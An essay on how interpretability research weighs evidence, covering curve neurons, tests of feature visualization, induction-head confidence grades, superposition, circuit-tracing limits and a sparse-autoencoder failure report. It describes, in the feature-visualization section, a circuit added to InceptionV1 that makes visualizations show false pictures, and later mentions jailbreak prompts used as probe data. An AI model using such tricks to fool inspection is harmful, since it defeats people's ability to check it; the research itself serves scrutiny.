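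All seven arguments also depend on the same network, the same research group and the same first guess. The authors say they understood the basics of the curve neurons the first time they looked at them, so their later work tested an idea they already held. Gorton found that a widely available conversion of InceptionV1 to different software had introduced small differences in one kind of layer, which significantly changed the model's behaviour. Anyone who repeated the seven arguments on that copy could have got results that agreed with one another but were wrong about the original.

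The list is valuable because the arguments often fail in different ways. For example, when the team tested a neuron in the next layer with drawings, it seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with some confusing responses at two other angles. Photographs revealed that it fires at the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, and the team decided that it was better described as detecting a tilted circle in three dimensions. The team would have misidentified this neuron using drawings alone, just as it might have mistaken a curve detector for a clock detector using photographs alone.

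Cammarata, Goh and colleagues concluded that researchers are unlikely to be missing something big about a neuron if every perspective on it agrees. That seems fair for the curve neurons, which they studied using optimised images, photographs, drawings and weights. Agreement is less reassuring when the perspectives all come from one method, or when what researchers might be missing is small.

### Testing feature visualization

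Other researchers have since tested the first argument more severely than any other. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked whether visualizations help people predict what a network will do. They used InceptionV1 and the 2017 version of feature visualization, which Olah had helped to develop. Participants saw reference images for one unit of the network, then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated it. The references were either synthetic visualizations or ordinary photographs that strongly excited or inhibited the unit. Ten people took part in the main experiment, and 23 in a second one that confirmed its findings.

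Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with visualizations, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs, which the researchers had meant as a simple baseline, they were correct 92% of the time and answered faster. When participants saw only one reference image, they were correct 65% of the time with visualizations and 73% with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople.

The visualizations were informative, but less so than a handful of photographs. Photographs had an advantage because the images to be judged were also photographs, though people usually want to understand how a network handles photographs. Borowski and colleagues took the test photographs from the extremes of each unit's activation to give participants the best chance, so both scores are probably higher than they would be on typical images. The experiment didn't test whether visualization establishes causation,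 which was the specific advantage Olah and colleagues had claimed for it. For example, a person who has seen ten clocks may correctly pick an eleventh without realising that the neuron detects curves.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) began by showing that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show almost anything. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with a classifier that distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. On photographs, a unit that detected feathers responded as before. During visualization, the circuit substituted a different signal, so the feather unit could produce a picture of a doughnut. The team could do this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

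The InceptionV1 network studied in 2020 had not been tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined the ordinary network. They took units in its last layer, which stand for known classes such as "cat", and compared how earlier layers processed visualizations and photographs of each class. If a visualization shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for visualizations were about as different from those for photographs of the same class as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

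They also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from such an image. Feature visualization looks for the input that activates a neuron most. Two neurons can share that input and behave quite differently on other inputs. For example, one might respond more and more weakly as a curve straightens, while the other fires at that exact curve and also, moderately, at cat faces. For neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the inputs with the highest and lowest activations can guarantee even a correct guess about whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Full guarantees exist only for extremely simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

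This result concerns guarantees and doesn't show that visualizations usually mislead. The test on the unmodified network also didn't cover the curve neurons, which lie only a few layers from the input. *Curve Detectors* had already warned that a neuron might behave differently at lower activations, and used photographs for that reason. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining them with other methods such as dataset examples. They add that this combination may also be unreliable, because other researchers have shown that people can manipulate dataset examples too.

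Researchers still use the method. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the 2017 technique to directions that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse", and finds the resulting pictures consistent with example photographs. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximization to sparse autoencoder features. Both add constraints, because maximizing activation alone tends to produce fine-grained noise that people can't interpret. *SALVE*, for example, penalizes extreme pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and randomly transforms the image at every step.

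Those constraints weaken the original argument. Olah and colleagues reasoned that visualization establishes a causal link because everything in the image was there to make the neuron fire more. But some of what a person sees, such as smooth outlines, may be there because of the constraints. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce outside biases, and proposes a replacement. It also criticises newer methods that use image generators guided by text prompts, arguing that turning an image into a prompt loses information.

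A sceptic can reject feature visualization without much weakening the case for the curve neurons. Drawn curves support the same causal claim more directly, because the experimenter controls exactly what changes from one picture to the next. Rejecting visualization weakens the case for the dog-head neuron more. Synthetic dog heads require a 3D model, and Olah and colleagues wrote that visualization and dataset examples alone were already quite a strong argument. Without visualization, that argument rests on photographs of dogs, which also contain fur, collars and grass.

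## Stated degrees of confidence

A list of seven arguments can leave a sceptic almost convinced or almost unmoved, depending on how far the arguments overlap. The authors usually know more about this than their readers do, so it helps if they state how confident they are. The team that suspects neuron 212 of detecting stripes could do so in at least four ways:

- A hedging word: "Neuron 212 may detect stripes." Someone who thinks this 10% likely and someone who thinks it 90% likely could both write that sentence, so hardly any later result would count against either of them.
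- A graded label: "Neuron 212 detects stripes (evidence: medium)." A reader can now tell which of the team's claims it considers better supported, but not how much support "medium" requires, unless the team defines it.
- A numerical probability: "We think it 80% likely that neuron 212 detects stripes." A single number like this is hard to prove wrong. But a reader could collect fifty claims that the team rated at 80% and check whether about forty held up.
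- A statistical interval: "Neuron 212 fired at 213 of 300 striped photographs, or 71% (95% interval: 66% to 76%)." The interval allows only for luck in which photographs the team drew. If they all show zebras, it is just as narrow, even though the neuron may be detecting zebras.

A graded confidence label can describe either the strength of the evidence or how strongly the authors believe the claim. In Bayesian terms, the strength of the evidence is the factor that multiplies the prior odds, and the belief is the resulting odds, so a far-fetched claim can remain unlikely even when the evidence for it is strong.

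*Zoom In* mostly expressed its confidence in words such as "speculative" and "anecdotal". Two years later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) graded the strength of each of its arguments. Other researchers have since tested its main claim several times, so the grades can be checked against their results.

### In-context learning and induction heads

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next, without any change to its weights. One way to measure it is few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples, such as countries with their capitals, and the model has to complete another. A broader way is to check how much easier tokens become to predict as a text goes on.

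Olsson and colleagues chose the broader approach because they wanted a measure that didn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they noted that few-shot learning had received more attention. They acknowledged that their measure does not isolate specific behaviours.

Their score is the model's loss at the 500th token minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so lower is better. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 20% at position 50 and 30% at position 500, its losses are 1.61 and 1.20, and its score is about −0.4. The team chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily but found that other choices didn't change its conclusions.

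An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern, usually written [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If token B came after token A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely when A appears again. In the small models that the team had reverse-engineered, this takes two heads in different layers. One head adds a record of the previous token to each token's list of numbers. The induction head then finds a position where this record matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

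In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, a model that has developed induction heads gets better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defined induction heads by their behaviour so that they could be found in models too complicated to reverse-engineer. The researchers showed a model a string of random tokens twice and looked for heads that attended to the token that came next the first time and made the model more likely to predict it. A head can pass this test by literal copying alone. But the paper put forward the much more ambitious hypothesis that such heads can also match things that are merely similar, such as a word and its translation, and that they may account for most in-context learning in large models.

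### Six arguments from 34 models

The team analysed 34 models. The small models had one to six layers. Some contained only attention heads, and others also contained MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons that full-sized language models have. A "full-scale" series ran from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The team also trained models with a modified attention mechanism and repeated some of the training on a different dataset. It saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model. It ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times, all in small models, because the computation required rises steeply with model size.

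Olsson and colleagues then made six arguments, a structure they credit to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive:

1. Timing: early in training, the improvement between tokens 50 and 500 jumps from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads form in the same narrow window. (It then stays near 0.4 in models of every size, which the team couldn't fully explain.)
2. Changing the architecture: one-layer models can't normally form induction heads. When the team modified attention so that they could, one-layer models gained in-context learning too, and two-layer models gained it earlier.
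3. Ablation: removing induction heads from small models greatly reduces in-context learning.
4. Examples: some heads in a 13-billion-parameter model pass the copying test and also do something more abstract. One helps translate between English, French and German.
5. Mechanism: researchers can read from the weights of a small model how an induction head works, and a head that works this way should improve predictions.
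6. Extrapolation: small and large models look alike on the team's measurements, so the same mechanism may be at work in both.

### The grades

For each argument, the team filled in a table with six cells. It graded the evidence for two sub-claims, that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and that they contribute the majority, in three classes of model. A summary table gives the strongest grade that any argument achieved in each cell:

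| Type of model | Induction heads contribute some | Induction heads contribute the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention-only | Strong, Causal | Strong, Causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, Causal | Medium, Causal |
| Large | Medium, Correlational & Mechanistic | Medium, Correlational |

Most grades have one word for the strength of the evidence and another for its kind. The timing argument gets "Medium, Correlational" in all six cells. The argument from mechanism gets "Strong, Mechanistic" for the claim that induction heads contribute something in small models and "Medium, Mechanistic" for the same claim in large ones. For the majority claim, it gets only "Weak, Mechanistic" in attention-only models and no grade elsewhere. The lower grades for the majority claim make sense because knowing how a part works can show that it contributes without showing how much. The argument from extrapolation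 has grades only for large models, and these are "Analogy", with no word for strength.

The hypothesis that made the paper interesting is in the bottom right cell. Its rating of "Medium" comes entirely from the timing argument, since the other arguments that apply there received only "Weak", "Plausibility" and "Analogy". Olsson and colleagues pointed out that the timing argument has a serious weakness, because models may learn to combine layers in general at that point in training, so that induction heads and other useful mechanisms appear together.

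Taking the strongest grade for each cell prevents six overlapping arguments from adding up to a higher grade than they justify, but it also means that a cell's grade can never fall. If the authors added ten arguments that came out badly, the summary would look the same.

The team described its case as circumstantial but said it was publishing anyway because later work could build on the results. It also expected indirect evidence to be common in interpretability, so it wanted to "establish a norm" of reporting such evidence even when it is inconclusive. This norm is safe only if readers can tell which findings are inconclusive, and the paper's prose doesn't make that very clear. It calls the evidence "preliminary and indirect" in one place and "relatively strong, though not conclusive" in another, so it is easier to hold the authors to the table.

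### Ablating heads in larger models

The biggest gap in the table was that nobody had removed induction heads from a large model. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed them from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, using few-shot tasks. In one task, the model saw ten four-letter sequences labelled "Foo" if they repeated two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. It then had to label a further sequence.

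Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. After Crosbie and Shutova disabled the 1% of heads that scored highest on the induction test, about ten of 1,024, its accuracy fell to 59.7%, not far above the 50% from guessing. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%. InternLM2-20B showed the same pattern more weakly, with accuracy falling from 88.1% to 73.4%.

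Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. This hurt performance about as much as disabling the heads, which suggests that the induction pattern is what matters. Earlier evidence that induction heads contribute something in large models was correlational, and these results added causal evidence. Crosbie and Shutova noted that they hadn't tested whether other mechanisms contribute too.

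In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested function-vector heads as a rival to induction heads in explaining in-context learning. Function-vector heads are attention heads whose output represents the task itself, such as "give the capital". To find them, a researcher shuffles the answers in a few-shot prompt so that the examples become useless, then replaces one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. If the correct answer becomes more likely, that head was carrying information about the task.

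In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the strongest 2% of induction heads and the strongest 2% of function-vector heads were mostly different heads. However, heads that scored highly on one test tended to score fairly highly on the other, so removing induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without sparing the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. When they spared those heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

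Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies, including Crosbie and Shutova's, may have attributed the effects of function-vector heads to induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment doesn't clearly rule this out, because it cut off attention to the answers in the few-shot examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had found that the heads with the largest effects on few-shot tasks attend most to such answers. Some of these heads didn't behave like induction heads on random repeated text, so they don't meet the 2022 definition of an induction head.

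If in-context learning means few-shot learning, these results are strong evidence against the majority claim for large models. Olsson and colleagues had used a different measure in 2022, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated their own ablations with that score and got nearly the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. They concluded that the choice of measure explained most of the disagreement with earlier work.

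*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three more models, including one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. Removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the loss-based score.

On the measure the 2022 team chose, induction heads mattered more than the one alternative they were compared with, which is consistent with the team's claim about large models. But nobody in these studies measured what share of the score induction heads provide, so the comparison doesn't show that they account for the majority of it.

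### What the score counts

If the score mainly measures copying, it is hardly surprising that copying heads explain most of it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one model, they ignored the loss on any token it could have predicted by repeating an earlier pair of tokens (31.7% of all tokens), so it gained little from learning to copy.

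The model that the researchers had discouraged from copying was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random text. They also trained a control model, ignoring the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the control was right 93.5% of the time, against 13.3% for the model discouraged from copying, so the smaller amount of training signal did not cause the drop.

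The researchers then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks that require producing an answer rather than finding it in the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China. The two did about equally well: the model discouraged from copying scored 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, the model discouraged from copying scored higher, 22.1% to 15.1%.

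The 2022 score, by contrast, jumped early in the ordinary model's training, as it had in 2022, but got worse over time in the model that was bad at copying. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the score using only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model's jump disappeared and the two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable.

Induction heads and the jump in the in-context learning score appear together largely because the score rewards copying. The jump is therefore poor evidence that other kinds of in-context learning begin at the same moment, which undermines the timing argument on which the paper's main hypothesis depended.

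The experiment's main results come from only one training run per condition. The altered training weakened induction heads without eliminating them. It also discouraged only exact copying, whereas the 2022 hypothesis was about heads that also match similar things. Şahin and colleagues partly addressed this with a stricter version that also ignored near-repetitions. That model did worse than the ordinary one on 17 of the 24 tasks where the two clearly differed. When the correct answers were kept out of the examples, it did better on 16 of 26. Approximate matching may therefore contribute more than exact copying, but the stricter version also ignored over half of the training tokens, which could itself have hurt performance.

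Copying also remains useful when the answer is already in the prompt. On three tasks about whole sentences, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 9.4% in the model discouraged from copying. This may be another reason Crosbie and Shutova found such large effects, since their prompts included the labels "Foo" and "Bar" for the model to copy.

### Which grades held up

The grade for "majority, large models" was the weakest in the summary, and later work has damaged that claim the most. If in-context learning means solving few-shot tasks, the claim looks wrong for the models researchers have tested. If it means the 2022 score, the claim may still be true but is much less interesting than it seemed.

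The claim that induction heads contribute something in large models is now better supported because the evidence is causal, at least for the loss-based score and for tasks where copying helps.

The claims about small attention-only models have held up best. Two outside researchers also found induction heads in replications printed with the paper, and one of those replications used small attention-only models. Singh and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small models on synthetic data and held chosen activations fixed during training to learn which parts of the circuit have to develop first. Their study adds detail about how these heads form but doesn't test what they do in large models.

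Later results are less consistent for small models with MLPs, where the claim that induction heads contribute something had the top grade, "Strong, Causal". In models below 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads had no more effect on the loss-based score than removing random heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the single strongest induction head clearly damaged performance on a copying test in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, but had weak or no effects in GPT-2 models. In Pythia-70M, removing the MLP from the same layer did more damage than removing the head. These experiments used different models and different kinds of ablation from the 2022 paper, so they don't refute it. But they suggest that the top grade was too high for small models in general, and they support the lower grade that paper gave the majority claim in models with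 MLPs.

The grades therefore put the claims in roughly the right order. The table separates types of model, but it doesn't separate the two meanings of in-context learning or different stages of training. Olsson and colleagues made both distinctions in the text, and both turned out to matter a great deal. The team wrote that its case was more solid for the moment when induction heads form than for the end of training, because a lot could change in between. Yin and Steinhardt later found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change their function as training continues.

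Confidence grades are also easy to lose when other people cite a paper. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) summarises the 2022 result by saying that ablating induction heads "wipes out most in-context learning", but omits that the team had done this only in small models. Yin and Steinhardt made the opposite mistake when they described the 2022 paper as a study of attention-only models with one to three layers, which leaves out most of its 34 models. Two surveys kept the distinction. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) notes that the theory covers models with two attention layers and needs further ablation studies, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) limits its statement about causal support to the attention-only model.

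### What does "medium" mean?

Olsson and colleagues never define the grade "medium", and they don't seem to have applied it consistently. They gave the timing argument the same grade for small models, with 200 snapshots each, as for large ones, with at most 15, although they wrote that a coincidence among 15 points in time is weaker evidence. They graded their ablation evidence "Medium, Causal" for the majority claim in small models with MLPs, but called it "only suggestive" in the text. "Large" is also vague, because the full-scale series includes a six-layer model with the same width and number of attention heads as the biggest of the small models.

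Medicine had a similar problem in the 1990s, when organisations that wrote clinical guidelines graded evidence on incompatible scales. A working group formed in 2000 developed GRADE, which many of those organisations now use. It rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. "Moderate" means the true effect of a treatment is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different.

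Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons: a risk of bias, results that disagree, too little data, signs that researchers left results unpublished, and indirectness, where the studies measured something other than what the reader needs to know. They can raise the rating of observational evidence for three reasons, including a large effect. The guidance suggests that an effect could count as large if, for example, a treatment at least halves or doubles a risk.

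GRADE's approach can be applied, if only loosely, to the claim that induction heads provide the majority of in-context learning in large models. The evidence was observational, so its rating would start at "low". The rating might then fall because fifteen snapshots per model may be too little data, and because the evidence was indirect for anyone interested in few-shot learning. Over 75% of the final score appeared in one short window, and a jump that large might raise the rating again, but the confounder the team described is a good reason not to raise it. The result would probably be "low" or "very low", either of which would have been a clearer warning to readers than "medium" was.

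GRADE differs in two other ways. The people who rate the evidence are usually not the people who ran the trials, whereas Olsson and colleagues graded their own work. And when several outcomes are critical to a decision, GRADE uses the lowest rating among them as the overall rating, whereas the 2022 summary uses the highest grade among several arguments. The two rules combine different things, since the arguments support a single claim and the outcomes are separate, but GRADE's rule makes it harder to overlook a poor result because of a good one.

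The best reply to the objection is that the second word in each grade gives readers much of the information that a definition of "medium" would. "Correlational" has a fairly clear meaning, and anyone can check it by confirming that the paper reports no ablation in a large model. A reader who distrusts "medium" can ignore it and still know what kind of evidence there is and which experiment is missing. Crosbie and Shutova later ran an experiment of that kind. GRADE's developers also had decades of cases in which randomised trials had overturned observational findings, so they knew roughly how far to trust each kind of evidence. Interpretability had no comparable record in 2022, and precise rules might have been arbitrary.

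GRADE doesn't remove judgement either, since two reviewers can disagree about whether a risk of bias is serious. But it requires them to give a reason for each step up or down, which the 2022 team could have done without any track record. Yin and Steinhardt used a simpler scale, marking each finding as either something their experiments directly showed or a conjecture that the results suggested. They marked the idea that function-vector heads perform more abstract computations as a conjecture.

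## Open questions, limits and negative results

A grade such as "medium" warns readers that the evidence for a claim is incomplete, but doesn't tell them what is missing. Many circuits-style papers cover this in sections on open questions, limitations and things that went wrong. Authors often run these together, although they mean quite different things for the paper's main claim. For the team that believes neuron 212 detects stripes, the differences look like this:

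| | What the team writes | What it tells a reader about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "Do other networks have stripe neurons?" | Nothing yet. The claim about neuron 212 could be true whatever the answer is. |
| Limitation | "We tested only photographs." | How far the evidence reaches. The claim may be wrong for drawings. |
| Unexplained observation | "The neuron also fires at a picture of fog, and we don't know why." | There may be a problem. The fog could be a fluke, or the neuron may detect something other than stripes. |
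| Null result | "Switching off the neuron made no measurable difference to how well the network recognises zebras." | The network may not need the neuron for zebras, if the test could have picked up a difference. |
| Failed method | "We tried feature visualization and got only noise." | Little about the neuron, but something about feature visualization. |

The term "negative results" covers both null results, which are about the network, and failed methods, which are about the researchers' tools. A null result depends on how sensitive the test was. For example, a test with only twenty photographs of zebras could easily miss a two-point drop in accuracy, because one extra mistake lowers accuracy by five percentage points. A test with 2,000 photographs probably wouldn't miss it.

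Authors can also make a gap in their evidence look like an opportunity. If a team claims that neuron 212 detects stripes of every kind but hasn't tested it on drawings, that is a limitation, and writing "Future work could explore drawings" makes it look like an open question.

### A score that stays the same

Olsson and colleagues put a section called "Unexplained Curiosities" after their six graded arguments about induction heads. The main one concerns their in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. Once induction heads have formed, a tiny two-layer model gets about the same score as a model with 13 billion parameters.

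It is awkward that the score varies so little between small and large models, because large models are generally much better at few-shot tasks. This suggests that the measure itself may be faulty. The team therefore checked whether its choice of tokens was responsible, by measuring from various positions to the last token in the context, the 8,192nd. The score still varied only slightly between models, and on some versions the small models did slightly better.

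Olsson and colleagues had a partial explanation for the constant score. Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of this advantage in the first ten tokens. After that, models of all sizes improve by roughly the same amount. In an invented example, a small model's loss falls from 3.0 at token 50 to 2.6 at token 500, and a large model's falls from 2.2 to 1.8, so both score −0.4. For a single token, the small model's probability for the right answer would rise from 5% to 7%, and the large model's from 11% to 17%. The team suggested that the same improvement is in some sense harder for the large model, which starts from a lower loss, and wrote that this made the constant score "strange" rather than "shocking".

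The explanation is also a reason to doubt the score. Some of the large models' early lead may come from knowing more about the world before they read anything, but Olsson and colleagues thought that these models also extract a lot of information from the first few tokens. The score starts at token 50, so it leaves out this early learning from context.

The later experiment by Şahin and colleagues found that the score mainly reflects copying, which suggests another explanation. How much a model can gain by copying depends largely on how often the text repeats itself, which is the same for every model. If a two-layer model with induction heads already copies well, a bigger model has little left to gain. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. But the paper's main hypothesis was about the majority of in-context learning as measured by this score, so the curiosity was an early sign that the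 score might not measure what most readers cared about.

Curiously, the ranking of models by learning speed also reverses at about the time induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues write that loss falls more slowly in small models than in large ones before this point and faster afterwards, though their next sentence seems to assume the opposite. They count the reversal as further evidence that this is an important transition in training. Like the timing argument, the reversal provides little evidence about induction heads in particular.

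### Open questions about superposition

In 2022 Anthropic researchers published a study of superposition in toy models. They gave very small networks more made-up features than the networks had neurons, to see how they stored them. When the features were rare enough, the networks packed several into the same neurons. The study ended with fourteen open questions, and other people soon began to answer some of them.

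One question was whether any toy model of superposition has an exact mathematical solution. Tom McGrath of DeepMind left out one minor term and solved the smallest case, in which a network has to store two features in a single number. The network can store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If only one feature is present, it recovers that feature perfectly, but if both are present they cancel out and it recovers neither. McGrath found that when both features are important and often present, the network may instead give each a weight of about 0.71. It then recovers both at full strength when both are present, and outputs both at half strength when only one is. The original team replied that it hadn't realised this could happen unless the two features were correlated.

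The team thought the most important practical question was how to control whether superposition occurs. Penalising activity in the hidden layer removed superposition from toy models but made them perform worse. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer later found a way to train toy models so that each neuron had a single feature. Their results suggested that this need not make performance worse, at least in some cases, but they answer the question only for toy models.

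Most researchers who work on full-sized models have left superposition in place and tried to separate the features afterwards, usually with sparse autoencoders. Researchers at Conjecture reported early success with this approach on toy data, where they knew the true features. But when Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran their own synthetic test for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features.

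Another question on the list is how realistic the toy models are. For readers who care about language models, this is a limitation, since the study may not apply to those models at all. The team's best evidence of realism was that its toy models reproduced known facts about larger networks, such as the mixture of single-meaning and polysemantic neurons within one layer. In a 2026 essay, Cammarata disputes how the field has read such evidence. The first question on the list, whether there is a statistical test for superposition, still matters because an accepted test might settle his disagreement with Nanda.

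None of these answers undermines the study's main claim that small networks can use superposition, and several outside researchers reproduced the study's basic results. How much the claim matters for large networks is uncertain.

### Where circuit tracing fails

Anthropic's 2025 papers on circuit tracing are unusually specific about their limitations. The method builds a stand-in for a language model by replacing the model's blocks of neurons with features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, it then graphs which features influenced each other and the model's answer.

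The team illustrated several limitations with prompts on which the method fails, such as "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that word because it followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this. The stand-in model copies its attention patterns from the original model and doesn't explain them, so the graph leaves out the interesting part of an induction head. The team acknowledged that earlier methods could explain such cases and that its own might be a step backwards here.

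The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. When the model correctly answers "B" to a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it copied the letter B from the list of options, but not how it knew that 1945 was right.

The stand-in also reproduces the model imperfectly. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features and left an average error of about 22% in the activations. In the graphs, this error appears as nodes that affect the answer but have no explanation. When the team gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

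Features can also be narrower than the names researchers give them. A true "say 'during'" feature should be active on every prompt that Haiku completes with "during", but the team wrote twelve such prompts and found no feature that was active on all of them. To compensate, the team usually groups similar features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

A stand-in could also give the right outputs by a different route from the original model. The team tested this by changing activations in both and comparing the effects, which were reasonably similar one layer later but grew less similar over subsequent layers. This limitation affects the main claims more than the others do, because a graph of a mechanism that the real model doesn't use is wrong, while an incomplete graph can still be right about what it includes. The team therefore tested the mechanisms in its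 case studies on the real model, though only coarsely, usually by changing several features at once.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and warned that their published examples are success cases. Without this figure, a reader of the case studies might reasonably assume that the method usually works. The researchers chose the prompts and judged which insights were satisfying, so the figure doesn't mean that they understand a quarter of what the model does. A team that tried only simple prompts could report a higher rate with the same method.

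The team checked its feature labels by giving Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and seeing exactly when each feature was active. Several labels that researchers had chosen based on text examples turned out to be wrong. For instance, they had labelled one feature as detecting sums that end in 5, but it detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The team expected such mistakes to be worse in areas like refusals, where nobody can list every case.

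### Sparse autoencoders against a simple baseline

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the most influential failure report in the field so far. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders but had no list of a model's true features to check them against. They reasoned that if autoencoders would ever be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already help researchers do something they couldn't easily do otherwise.

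The team chose the task of detecting whether a user's prompt has harmful intent. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations at some layer. Researchers set the weights using prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The team compared such probes with ones that could use only one or a few autoencoder features. It expected the autoencoder probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

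The team used Gemma 2 9B, an openly available language model from Google, with 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wording designed to trick a model into complying. The team also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The unfamiliar prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from training.

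The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes with a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training set. Probes with around 20 features could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind. But they did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the reverse of what the team had predicted. It isn't clear how much worse, because their performance is described as "distinctly worse" in the summary, but according to a later passage, five or more features largely close the gap.

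The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' approximate copies of the activations. With the original autoencoders, this lowered the score by only about 0.001 on training prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data reduced the drop on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039. The autoencoders had apparently discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

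In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe one way autoencoders did help. One of the best autoencoder features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team removed this and similar giveaways before comparing the autoencoders with linear probes. That probably helped the probes, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But the team also found that simpler methods could reveal such problems about as well.

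The experiment shows that current autoencoders are a poor choice for this task, but its implications for features are less clear. Smith and colleagues listed several possible explanations and guessed that the answer was a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would fail. The autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or they may have represented accidental patterns just as well as real ones.

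Autoencoders also could not have done much better than linear probes on this task, since no method can score much above 0.999. Smith and colleagues would have considered it a success if autoencoders had come close in a clearly different way, but a task on which linear probes struggle would have better tested whether autoencoders add anything.

### The decision and the replies

The team decided to give basic autoencoder research lower priority and look into other topics, such as how models differ from one another. It still considered autoencoders useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but suspected that the field had put too much effort into them. It wrote that its own results were disheartening but not enough to justify the change, and it also relied on other groups' negative results on probing, making models forget things and steering their behaviour.

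These other results weren't all independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and the DeepMind report. But they had spent years developing autoencoders and had little to gain from finding that the method didn't work.

Some readers of the DeepMind report still favoured autoencoders. One argued that the task was unfair because researchers had started with a human concept and trained the linear probe to find it. An autoencoder might have found the model's own slightly different concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful", and scored worse where the two differed. The commenter suggested testing how well each method predicts the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. This is a good argument against taking the result as evidence that autoencoders miss the model's real concepts. It is a weaker defence of their usefulness,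 because someone who wants to catch harmful requests needs a detector for the human concept.

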